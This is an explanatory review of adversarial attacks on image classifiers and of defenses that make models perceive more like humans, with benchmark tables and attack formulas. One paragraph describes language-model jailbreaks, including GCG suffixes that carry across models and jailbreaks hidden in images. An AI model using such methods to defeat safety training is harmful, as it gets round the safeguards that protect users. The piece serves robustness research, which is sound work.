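# Making model perception more humanlike as a defense against adversarial inputs

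## Adversarial inputs and the ways a model can be humanlike

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake. Most of the research concerns photographs. An attacker slightly changes the pixel values of a photograph that an image classifier, which assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, had labeled correctly. The classifier then gives a different label, although the two versions look the same to a person. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2014. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports that such a change exists for virtually any image that a network classifies correctly.

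The failure is a mismatch between the image differences that affect a model's output and those that matter to a person. It therefore seems natural to build or train models that perceive more as people do. Researchers have tried this in many ways, from networks that favor shape over texture to networks fitted to recordings from monkey brains. Judging these attempts requires defining some terms, because "robust" and "humanlike" each have several meanings, and a result often depends on which one the researchers measured.

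Let x be the image written as a list of numbers, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker wants the change δ that solves:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by at most four levels. Some researchers instead limit the overall length of δ (the ℓ2 norm), and their ε values are not comparable with per-pixel ones. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack at a stated ε.

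### Why tiny changes add up

A very simple model explains most of why a change of four levels out of 255 can matter. Suppose the model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and picks one label if the sum is high and another if it is low. A change δ moves the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker changes every pixel value by the full ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Every term then adds to the total, so the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

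A standard input for ImageNet, the usual test collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. If every weight has a size of 0.01, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε, the most any value may change, is 4/255, then changing one value can move the score by less than 0.0002. Changing all of them can move it by 0.01 × 150,528 × 4/255, or about 23.6. Classifiers commonly exponentiate scores to turn them into probabilities, so if the score is the gap between two labels, a shift of 23.6 multiplies the odds by about 18 billion.

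Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin flip decides the direction for each pixel value, most of the terms cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.06, nearly 400 times less. Close to any given image, a deep network behaves somewhat like a weighted sum, with the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value) in place of the weights. Real networks show the same contrast. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that only noise of very large variance fools most of them, because the boundary between two labels lies far from a typical image in most directions and very close in the few that an attacker searches for.

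### Attacks, and defenses that only look strong

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs.

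Gradient masking makes a model look robust when it is not, because gradient attacks fail to find misclassified images that exist within the budget. This weakness of gradient attacks has misled many researchers. For example, a defense might round pixel values before classifying. The rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein (2020) responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and maximize different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model assign another label. Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that push the model toward an error. It uses no gradients,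 so gradient masking does not hinder it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published defenses, and the robust accuracies originally reported were often more than ten points too high, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing. The choice of attack matters a little even for a model that does not mask its gradients. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report that a robust ResNet-101 network has 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

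AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, because it isn't tailored to a particular defense the way an adaptive attack is. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, a defense named MeanSparse has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes, ε = 8/255). MeanSparse adds an operation to an already robust network that suppresses small variations in its internal activity. An attack that replaces this operation with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse, so the apparent gain was an artifact of the test. In a 2019 checklist, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes, Carlini and colleagues recommended that testers run adaptive attacks, vary the attacks, and verify that each has converged. *RobustBench* generally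 admits only defenses that have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimization loop when classifying, because defenses that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. Several humanlike defenses include random noise, so their reported robustness needs more checking than most.

The defense that has held up best is adversarial training. At each training step an inner attack, usually a few steps of PGD, finds a damaging δ for each image, and the outer loop adjusts the weights θ to classify the damaged image correctly:

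minimize over θ the sum over training images of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The formula contains nothing about people. The method also takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, according to a figure cited by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. The robustness it produces can be narrow. In a demonstration that Croce and colleagues include with their software, a standard network classified 74.4% of heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but a humanlike visual system ought to cope with fog.

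Language models can also fail through jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safety training should have made it refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Text has no pixel values to adjust slightly, so an attacker swaps whole tokens (words or pieces of words). One method, GCG, uses gradients to choose a suffix that the attacker appends to a forbidden request. *Auto-ART* notes that a suffix found for one safety-trained model can also work on another. A person would notice such a suffix because it tends to look like gibberish. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so an attacker can adjust pixels again and might hide a jailbreak in an ordinary-looking picture.

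### Behavior, sensitivity and representation

A model can resemble a person in its answers, in the parts of the signal it depends on, or in its internal workings.

Behavior is the easiest to test. One measure is the share of images on which a model and a person choose the same label. Another is shape bias, which researchers test with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that match either the shape or the texture, shape bias is the share that match the shape. Suppose a model sees 100 such images, labels 15 by their shape and 45 by their texture, and gives unrelated labels to the other 40. Its shape bias is 15 out of 60, or 25%. A model can therefore raise its shape bias by getting worse at recognizing texture, even if it recognizes no more shapes than before.

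Sensitivity concerns the information a model needs to answer at all. An image combines coarse and fine patterns, and spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is, in cycles per image. A gradual fade from light to dark across the whole picture has a low frequency, while the hairs of a cat's coat have a high one. Adding noise at one frequency at a time shows which frequencies an observer depends on, because recognition breaks down when those are disrupted. People depend on a fairly narrow band to recognize objects. A network that relies on other frequencies may give the same answers as people on clean photographs and still be vulnerable to changes that people disregard.

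Resemblance in representation means that the model's internal activity is like activity in the brain. The comparison is usually with the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that handles object recognition, running from primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Since no unit in a network corresponds to any particular neuron, the comparison has to be indirect. Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares distances. Take three images: a cat, a dog and a truck. Record how a population of neurons responds to each, and for every pair of images compute how different the two response patterns are, for example as one minus their correlation. Do the same with the units in one layer of a network. Made-up numbers show the idea:

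| Pair of images | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Dog and truck | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cat and truck | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Network A ranks the pairs in the same order as the brain, so the rank correlation between the two columns is 1. Network B ranks them in the reverse order, perhaps because the cat and the truck share a color, so its correlation is −1. With 100 images there would be 4,950 pairs instead of three, but the calculation is the same. A common alternative is to fit a regression from the network's units to each recorded neuron on some of the images and check its predictions on the rest. Brain alignment is the general term for both kinds of score.

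Brain-Score, which Schrimpf and colleagues began in 2018, is a collection of such tests. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) used a version with 106 benchmarks in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. The neural benchmarks compare a model with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. The behavioral ones check whether a model reproduces human responses in recognition experiments. A third group, named "engineering", measures performance on distorted or unusual images and includes tests of shape against texture, which might seem to belong under behavior. The average Brain-Score therefore combines quite different measures, and Hoak and colleagues cite work showing that it can overweight behavior at the expense of the neural data. What "more brain-like" means for a given model therefore depends on which benchmarks were used.

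### The argument for the defense, and its gap

The argument for making models see more as people do is that it should make them more robust. Changes within a small budget hardly ever fool people, although Reznik and colleagues cite experiments in which images optimized against robust networks also shifted human answers. A model that saw as people do would therefore be just as hard to fool with such changes.

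A model that gave the human answer to every possible image would also give it to attacked images, but actual models resemble people only in part. Researchers measure that resemblance on images they choose before the attacker chooses any. A model can do well on average over ordinary photographs and still fail on a slightly altered version of any one of them. On RobustBench, for example, the standard ResNet-50 network classifies 76.52% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but 0% under attack at 4/255. Brain comparisons have the same limitation. The table of cats, dogs and trucks doesn't include the cat plus δ, so Network A could score a perfect 1 and still represent the attacked cat as a truck.

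Reznik and colleagues showed the difference between given images and chosen images unusually clearly. They paired off four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures that the two classifiers in a pair would confidently place in different categories. Sixty people each viewed a share of the 1,008 resulting pictures and chose between the two categories. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance.

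That last comparison sounds worse than it is. The two classifiers in a pair always disagree, so exactly one of them matches the person's answer, and the average over the four must be 50%. The design did not force the failures to be spread so evenly, though, and no classifier was clearly more humanlike than the others. The result for 17 other robust models, which were not used to produce the pictures, is probably more informative. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

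These pictures are not small changes to photographs, and the experiment tests whether robust models are more humanlike, whereas the defense needs more humanlike models to be robust. Some evidence does link the two properties. In earlier work by Golan and colleagues on simpler images, people's judgments tended to match the adversarially trained model's when it disagreed with an ordinary one. But Hoak and colleagues surveyed 118 models and found only a weak link between average alignment and robust accuracy. Whether partial resemblance to humans carries over to images an attacker picks has to be tested, and the answer may well differ for behavior, sensitivity and representation. Even if a model is both humanlike and robust, the resemblance may not be what makes it robust. Training on blurred images, for instance, could make a network less sensitive to fine detail, and so harder to attack, whether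 or not the blur had anything to do with human eyes.

### What adversarial training already achieves

A humanlike defense has to beat other defenses, not only an undefended network. RobustBench is the usual benchmark, and these selected entries from its ImageNet table at ε = 4/255 are ranked by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has established for each model. Swin-L is a large transformer network, and ResNet-50 is a smaller, older network used in many experiments on humanlike vision.

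| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, MIMIR training (ranked first) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues (second) | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse (third) | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (best of its kind) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The ranking depends on the attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), an analysis of the leaderboard's models, uses only AutoAttack and ranks MeanSparse first, at 62.12%. RobustBench's lower figure presumably reflects a stronger attack, as on CIFAR-10. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table is somewhat out of date. It also omits a billion-parameter network that Wang and colleagues adversarially trained on more than a billion web images. That network reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation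 budget, and they list its clean accuracy as 83.9%. It is a better guide than the models in the table to what adversarial training can achieve when cost is not a constraint.

A defense built on ResNet-50 should be compared with the 34.96% robust accuracy that adversarial training achieves. Raising the network's robust accuracy from zero to 10% at 4/255 would be a real effect, but less than a third of that figure. The comparison should also use the same attack budget. In the linear example, an attacker can move the score by 5.9 with a budget of 1/255 and by 23.6 with 4/255. Hoak and colleagues deliberately tested at 1/255 and below so that the models' accuracies would differ rather than all fall to zero. On the smaller CIFAR datasets, where the convention is 8/255, the best robust accuracies in RobustBench's tables are 73.71% for CIFAR-10 and 42.66% for CIFAR-100.

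Adversarial training does reduce accuracy on clean images, which leaves an opening for a humanlike defense. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same architectures and found the robust models 8.5 points less accurate on average, with one slight exception. For the ResNet-50 in the table, the loss is 12.5 points. A humanlike defense that lost less accuracy on ordinary images could be worth having even if its robust accuracy were lower, provided that its robustness survived an attack designed against it.

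## Training on restyled images to favor shape over texture

A change of four levels per pixel hardly moves the outline of a cat, but it can add a lot of the fine detail that distinguishes fur from feathers. If people recognize the cat by its outline and a network recognizes it by its fur, that might explain why the change fools only the network. Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, suggests that reliance on texture is perhaps the main reason that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are vulnerable to such changes. If so, teaching them to use shape instead would be a defense.

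### The cue-conflict test

The best-known evidence that networks rely more on texture than on shape comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles, in 16 everyday categories. They then used a style-transfer algorithm to give the objects these textures, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. Of the 1,280 resulting images, 1,200 combined a shape and a texture from different categories. Four standard networks had correctly classified all the original objects and textures, so a network that labeled the altered cat "elephant" could still recognize the cat in the original photograph.

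Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and picked one of the 16 categories. Their shape bias was 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Ten other people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shape and report the texture.

Shape bias is best read as a score on one particular test, and that score leaves out many of a network's answers. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen ran six networks on the 1,200 images, and each gave a shape or texture answer on only 669 to 877 of them. *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (2022) also criticizes this omission and adds that the test favors models trained on style-transferred images. The result also depends somewhat on how the conflicting images are made. The networks' texture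 bias was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues simply filled silhouettes with texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that the networks have a texture bias at all, using tests that suppress cues instead of setting them against each other.

### Stylized-ImageNet

To make a network use shape, Geirhos and colleagues built a training set in which texture was useless. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the original label. The repainting method, AdaIN, first runs the photograph through a network that produces a stack of feature maps, each recording where a certain visual pattern occurs and how strongly. It then gives each map the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the corresponding map for the painting:

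new map = σ(painting) × [map − μ(photo)] / σ(photo) + μ(painting)

A second network turns the altered maps back into a picture. Each pattern stays relatively strong or weak in the same places, so the cat's outline mostly survives. The overall strength of each pattern, which accounts for much of what we see as texture, now comes from the painting. Since the painting has nothing to do with the label, a network trained on these pictures can't learn to associate a certain kind of brushstroke with "cat".

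Restyling removes most of the local information useful for classification. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with a network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show an outline. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% of restyled images, even after training on them. An unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0% on the same two tests.

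Training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ordinary photographs raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The researchers made the cue-conflict test images with a different style-transfer algorithm, so familiarity with the test's artwork does not fully explain the increase. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.13% to 60.18%. Training on both sets together brought it back to 74.59%, and a further round on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.72%, slightly above the original. But that last round seems to have undone much of the effect of the stylized training. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested the same networks on stylized images in 16 categories and found that accuracy was 91.00% before the extra round and 45.00% after it. A network that had never trained on such images scored 37.12%.

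The "robustness" in the subtitle of the paper by Geirhos and colleagues means robustness to distortions such as noise, blur and fog, which nobody optimizes against a particular network. The shape-trained network did better than the standard one on nearly all the distortions in their main experiment, except low-pass filtering (a form of blurring). On ImageNet-C, a separate benchmark of 15 corruptions, the network trained only on stylized images had a mean corruption error of 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. It did better on noise but worse on zoom blur, changed brightness and JPEG compression. Training on both stylized and ordinary images lowered the error to 69.3.

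### Shape, or just more varied images?

Repainting photographs makes their texture uninformative, and it also shows the network a far greater variety of images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained small ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, adding different kinds of altered images. One kind was edge maps, black-and-white line drawings that an edge detector makes from the photographs. Edge maps contain shape but no texture, and they don't vary in style. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the resulting shape bias, and the average accuracy on 15 kinds of corruption.

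| Images used besides plain photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.69% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.01% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.64% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.55% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 78.96% |

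Mummadi and colleagues attribute the improved robustness to corruptions from training on stylized images to the variety of styles, and regard the shape bias as a byproduct. Training on edge maps more than tripled the shape bias but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images, and the network that handled corruptions best had only a middling shape bias. They measure shape bias by counting shape answers, which ranks edge maps above stylized photographs. The usual ratio also includes texture answers, and it reverses that ranking because the network trained on stylized photographs almost never answered by texture. Their conclusion holds on either measure. Styles taken from other photographs in the training set worked nearly as well as those taken from paintings.

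Some results do link shape bias to robustness. *Edges to Shapes to Concepts* (Tripathi, 2023) reports that an edge-based augmentation raised shape bias and improved results on ImageNet-C. But an augmentation can easily do both without one causing the other, and the edge maps used by Mummadi and colleagues raised shape bias without improving robustness.

Augmentation can also cause texture bias. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found that convolutional networks learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture when the training labels are based on shape. Architecture and training objective had only a small effect on the bias, while augmentation had a much larger one. Standard ImageNet training cuts a random piece out of each photograph and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat still contains fur but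 often no recognizable outline, so the network learns to identify cats by their fur. When Hermann and colleagues used larger crops and added color distortion, noise and blur, the resulting networks classified most images with conflicting shape and texture by shape.

Networks trained on ordinary photographs may already detect shapes but give them little weight. Mummadi and colleagues froze the filters of one such network, then used stylized images to retrain only the few parameters that scale and shift its internal signals. The number of answers it based on shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400.

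### Attacks on shape-trained networks

None of this involves an attacker, but two groups have attacked the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained, and the table shows both sets of results. The PGD column comes from Gavrikov and Keuper, who used a perturbation budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual one, because the accuracy of undefended networks collapses at larger budgets. The last column comes from *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2019).

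| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 0.5/255 | Accuracy under a universal perturbation, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 18.39% | 7.5% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 12.33% | 7.7% |
| Both | 74.6% | 22.47% | 8.3% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 21.23% | 11.8% |

The network with the 81% shape bias was the easiest to fool with PGD. Its lower clean accuracy explains at most part of this, because under attack it kept 20% of its correct classifications, compared with 24% for the standard network. Training on both sets helped by about four points, and *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) also reports that a network trained on both beats the standard one under PGD at several budgets. Gavrikov and Keuper's accuracies under attack may all be too high, because their attack took steps four times as large as the budget and so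 could only search coarsely.

The four-point gain is also smaller than the gains from other kinds of augmentation. In the same test, a network trained with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each photograph, had 30.96% robust accuracy. A newer general-purpose training recipe, designed for clean accuracy, gave 39.90%, and adversarial training at a budget of 1/255 gave 66.39%. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) proposes training on images whose shape and texture conflict and rewarding the network for recognizing both. It reports better robustness than ordinary training against FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. Under Gavrikov and Keuper's 40-step attack, the debiased network reached 25.99% and a version trained to favor shape alone reached 25.18%, so favoring shape seems to have given no advantage over using both cues.

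A universal perturbation is a single pattern δ that fools a network on most images, whatever they show. Co and colleagues searched for it much as PGD does, but they raised the loss summed over batches of images:

maximize over δ the sum over images of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

The last column shows each network's accuracy under the pattern that worked best against it at ε = 10/255. Shape training made almost no difference to this accuracy, but it changed which patterns worked. The pattern optimized for the standard network raised the stylized-only network's error rate only from 39.8% on clean images to 48.3%. Co and colleagues conclude that training on stylized images shifts the set of features a network is vulnerable to instead of shrinking it.

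Co and colleagues tried to exploit this by averaging the predictions of three of the networks. The combination was 76.02% accurate on clean images and 20.37% accurate under the most damaging of their patterns. But they had computed each pattern against a single network, not the combination. An attacker who knows about the averaging can compute gradients through all three networks at once, and they did not test that.

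### Edge maps as an extra input

Borji's main method gives the network shape information by adding an edge map to its input as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. The Canny edge detector labels each pixel as edge or not edge based on how sharply the brightness changes there, and a small perturbation changes few of these labels. Borji then trains the network adversarially on all four channels. In the full version, the defense discards the edge map that arrives with an attacked input and computes a new one from the attacked image.

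The defense combines the extra channel, adversarial training, and the re-detection of edges. Borji's results on CIFAR-10, under 40 steps of PGD at 8/255, allow a comparison.

| Input to the network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 1.8% | 45.0% |
| Image and edge map | 1.9% | 42.9% |
| Image and edge map, edges re-detected at test time | 30.6% | 50.4% |
| Image and edge map, edges re-detected in training and at test time | not reported | 66.1% |

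The full defense has excellent reported results, but the edge map alone added no robustness. Adversarial training added the first 43 points, and re-detecting the edges added another 21. The full defense reached 83.4% clean accuracy, compared with 80.7% for the adversarially trained network without edges and 88.7% for an undefended network.

The 21 points are doubtful, however, because of how the attack worked. Canny's yes-or-no decisions have no useful gradient, so PGD could not compute how changing a pixel would change the edge map. Instead, it altered the edge map directly, as if it were an independent fourth channel, and the defense then discarded those alterations. When the defense kept them, the same fully trained network had an accuracy of 15.5%, so PGD had evidently relied heavily on changes to a channel that a real attacker doesn't control. A proper attack would optimize pixel changes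 to mislead the network through both the image and the recomputed edges.

Borji did try to work around the problem. One experiment replaced Canny with an edge detector that has usable gradients, and another trained a network to imitate Canny on handwritten digits. The attacks worked very well on these substitutes but mostly failed on the real defense. Other perturbations might still work against it. The re-detecting defense also withstood the Boundary attack, a black-box method, which is better evidence. But Borji ran that attack on small gray images of digits and clothing, where the outline nearly determines the class. The obvious missing test on CIFAR-10 is the one that exposed MeanSparse, which here would mean running the real edge detector forward and using a smooth stand-in for its gradient. Until someone does that, gradient masking explains the 21 points at least as well as shape does.

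### Adversarial training produces shape bias

Shape bias and robustness often occur together because adversarial training produces both. Chen and colleagues adversarially trained three networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no stylized images. Average shape bias rose from about 25% to 67%, and ResNet-50's rose from 22% to 70%. The researchers then altered photographs that both the standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had classified correctly. When only the silhouette remained, the adversarially trained version recognized 22.30% of them and the standard version 3.95%. When the researchers cut the photographs into squares and shuffled them, which destroys shape and keeps texture, the adversarially trained version recognized 34.46% and the standard version 58.04%.

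*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) found the same effect in smaller and wider convolutional networks and in transformers, whether training limited the change to each pixel or the overall length of the perturbation. But adversarial training did not make the networks humanlike in general. After training at 4/255, ResNet-50's accuracy on low-contrast images fell from 83.6% to 29.3%, while people score 66.1%.

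Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements show how shape bias grows with the training budget. They attacked every network at 0.5/255, as before.

| Training budget of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 21% | 76.15% | 18.39% |
| 0.5/255 | 37% | 73.74% | 65.11% |
| 1/255 | 45% | 72.04% | 66.39% |
| 2/255 | 54% | 69.09% | 65.25% |
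| 4/255 | 62% | 63.87% | 61.22% |
| 8/255 | 72% | 54.53% | 52.57% |

The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet has a higher shape bias (81%) than any of the adversarially trained networks, but its robust accuracy is 12.33%. If their robustness came from shape bias, this network should be robust too.

Chen and colleagues examined how adversarial training changes networks internally. In AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the filters became smoother and so let less pixel-level noise through, but in ResNet-50 they became slightly less smooth on average. Individual units mostly responded to simple patterns and colors, and did not strongly detect either shape or texture. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training penalizes reliance on fine detail, which an attacker can easily change, so the network relies more on larger structures such as outlines. Shape bias would then be a side effect of the protection.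 This would also explain why tests of shape against texture predict robust accuracy across large collections of models, some of them adversarially trained.

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Among those without adversarial training, shape bias did not correlate significantly with robustness to attack. Among the adversarially trained ones, robust accuracy peaked at a shape bias of about 50%. That peak probably reflects the weakness of the attack more than an ideal balance of shape and texture. The network trained at 8/255 kept 96% of its correct answers under attack, the largest share in the table, and its robust accuracy was lower only because it had fewer correct answers before the attack.

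Across all 48 networks, higher shape bias did go with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Texture helps identify objects, so a network that stops using it loses accuracy. The effect on robustness depends on the training method. Adversarial training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and raised accuracy under attack by 48 points, while training on stylized images alone lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and left the network easier to fool.

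## A simulated primary visual cortex in front of the network

Another way to make a network more humanlike is to build part of the visual system into it instead of changing the training images. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) does this with V1, the first cortical area involved in object recognition.

The work started from a correlation across 30 networks trained on ImageNet. The better a network predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 pictures of textures and noise, the more accurate it remained under PGD attacks with very small budgets (r = 0.85). The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than all the others, but the correlation held without them (r = 0.73).

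This doesn't show that resembling V1 protects a network. Adversarial training evidently produces both the resemblance and the robustness, as it does with shape bias and robustness, and something similar might be true of the other 27 networks. Dapello and colleagues therefore built a V1-like stage by hand to test whether it would make a network more robust.

### The fixed front end

The VOneBlock replaces the first layers of an ordinary network, and the combination is called a VOneNet. The block filters an image, applies a nonlinear function, and then adds random noise. Its weights stay fixed while the rest of the network trains on ImageNet as usual.

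A V1 neuron typically responds to stripes or edges of a certain width and orientation at a certain place in view. The usual mathematical description of this preference is a Gabor filter, a patch of stripes that fades out away from its center:

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) × exp[−½(u²/σ₁² + v²/σ₂²)] × cos(2πfu + φ)

Here u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ are the pixel's coordinates after rotation by θ. The cosine makes the stripes, f is their spatial frequency, and φ shifts them sideways. The exponential makes them fade over a distance σ₁ across the stripes and σ₂ along them. The filter's output at a location is the sum of the surrounding pixels weighted by G, so it is large where the image contains matching stripes.

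The block has 512 such filters, each 25 × 25 pixels and applied to one color channel. Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' orientations, frequencies and sizes at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in monkey V1, whereas an ordinary network would learn the filter weights. They assumed an image spans 8 degrees of the visual field, which puts the frequencies between about 4 and 45 cycles per image.

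Half of the filters then imitate simple cells, which means only that negative outputs become zero. The other half imitate complex cells, which respond to stripes regardless of exactly where the light and dark bars fall. Each complex cell combines the outputs R of two copies of a filter whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

C = √[(R(φ)² + R(φ + π/2)²) / 2]

If the stripes in the image move slightly, one copy's output falls as the other's rises, and C hardly changes.

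The noise imitates the irregular firing of real neurons. A V1 neuron fires a different number of times each time the same picture appears, and the variance of this count is roughly equal to its mean. The VOneBlock scales its outputs to match the firing of V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds, and then adds noise of the same variance:

noisy R = R + √R × z, where z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution

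The average response to a picture is 0.324 spikes, so the noise has a typical size of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is larger than the response. The noise stays on during both training and use.

### Accuracy under weak attacks

Dapello and colleagues ran six PGD attacks, each with 64 steps, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Two limited the change in each pixel value, to 1/1020 and 1/255 respectively, and the other four limited the overall size of the change. The table shows results averaged over the six attacks. The last row shows a network trained on stylized images and on noise optimized to confuse it.

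| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50 with VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50, stylized images and adversarial noise | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

The VOneBlock nearly matched adversarial training on this test. It lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points instead of 13.2, and it didn't need the compute-intensive extra training. It also made AlexNet and CORnet-S, a network loosely modeled on the ventral stream, more robust to attack, although the paper shows these results only in a chart. On corrupted images, the average gain was small, and the effect varied widely by type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images but fell from 43.6% to 30.1% in fog.

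The attacks were very weak, however. A budget of 1/1020 is a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the image with ordinary whole-number pixel values would erase the change. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, trained a slightly modified VOneNet and also tested it at larger budgets. Its accuracy was 62.6% at 1/1020, 30.4% at 1/255 and 1.2% at 4/255. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 on RobustBench has 34.96% at 4/255. Dapello and colleagues estimate that a VOneNet withstands changes about four times as large as an ordinary network does, but it is still almost defenseless at the standard budget of 4/255.

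### Which parts matter

To find out where the robustness came from, Dapello and colleagues retrained the network six times, each time with one part of the VOneBlock removed or altered. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the full version.

| Part removed | Under attack | On corrupted images | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 measurements (filter settings drawn uniformly instead) | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
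| High-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| Noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

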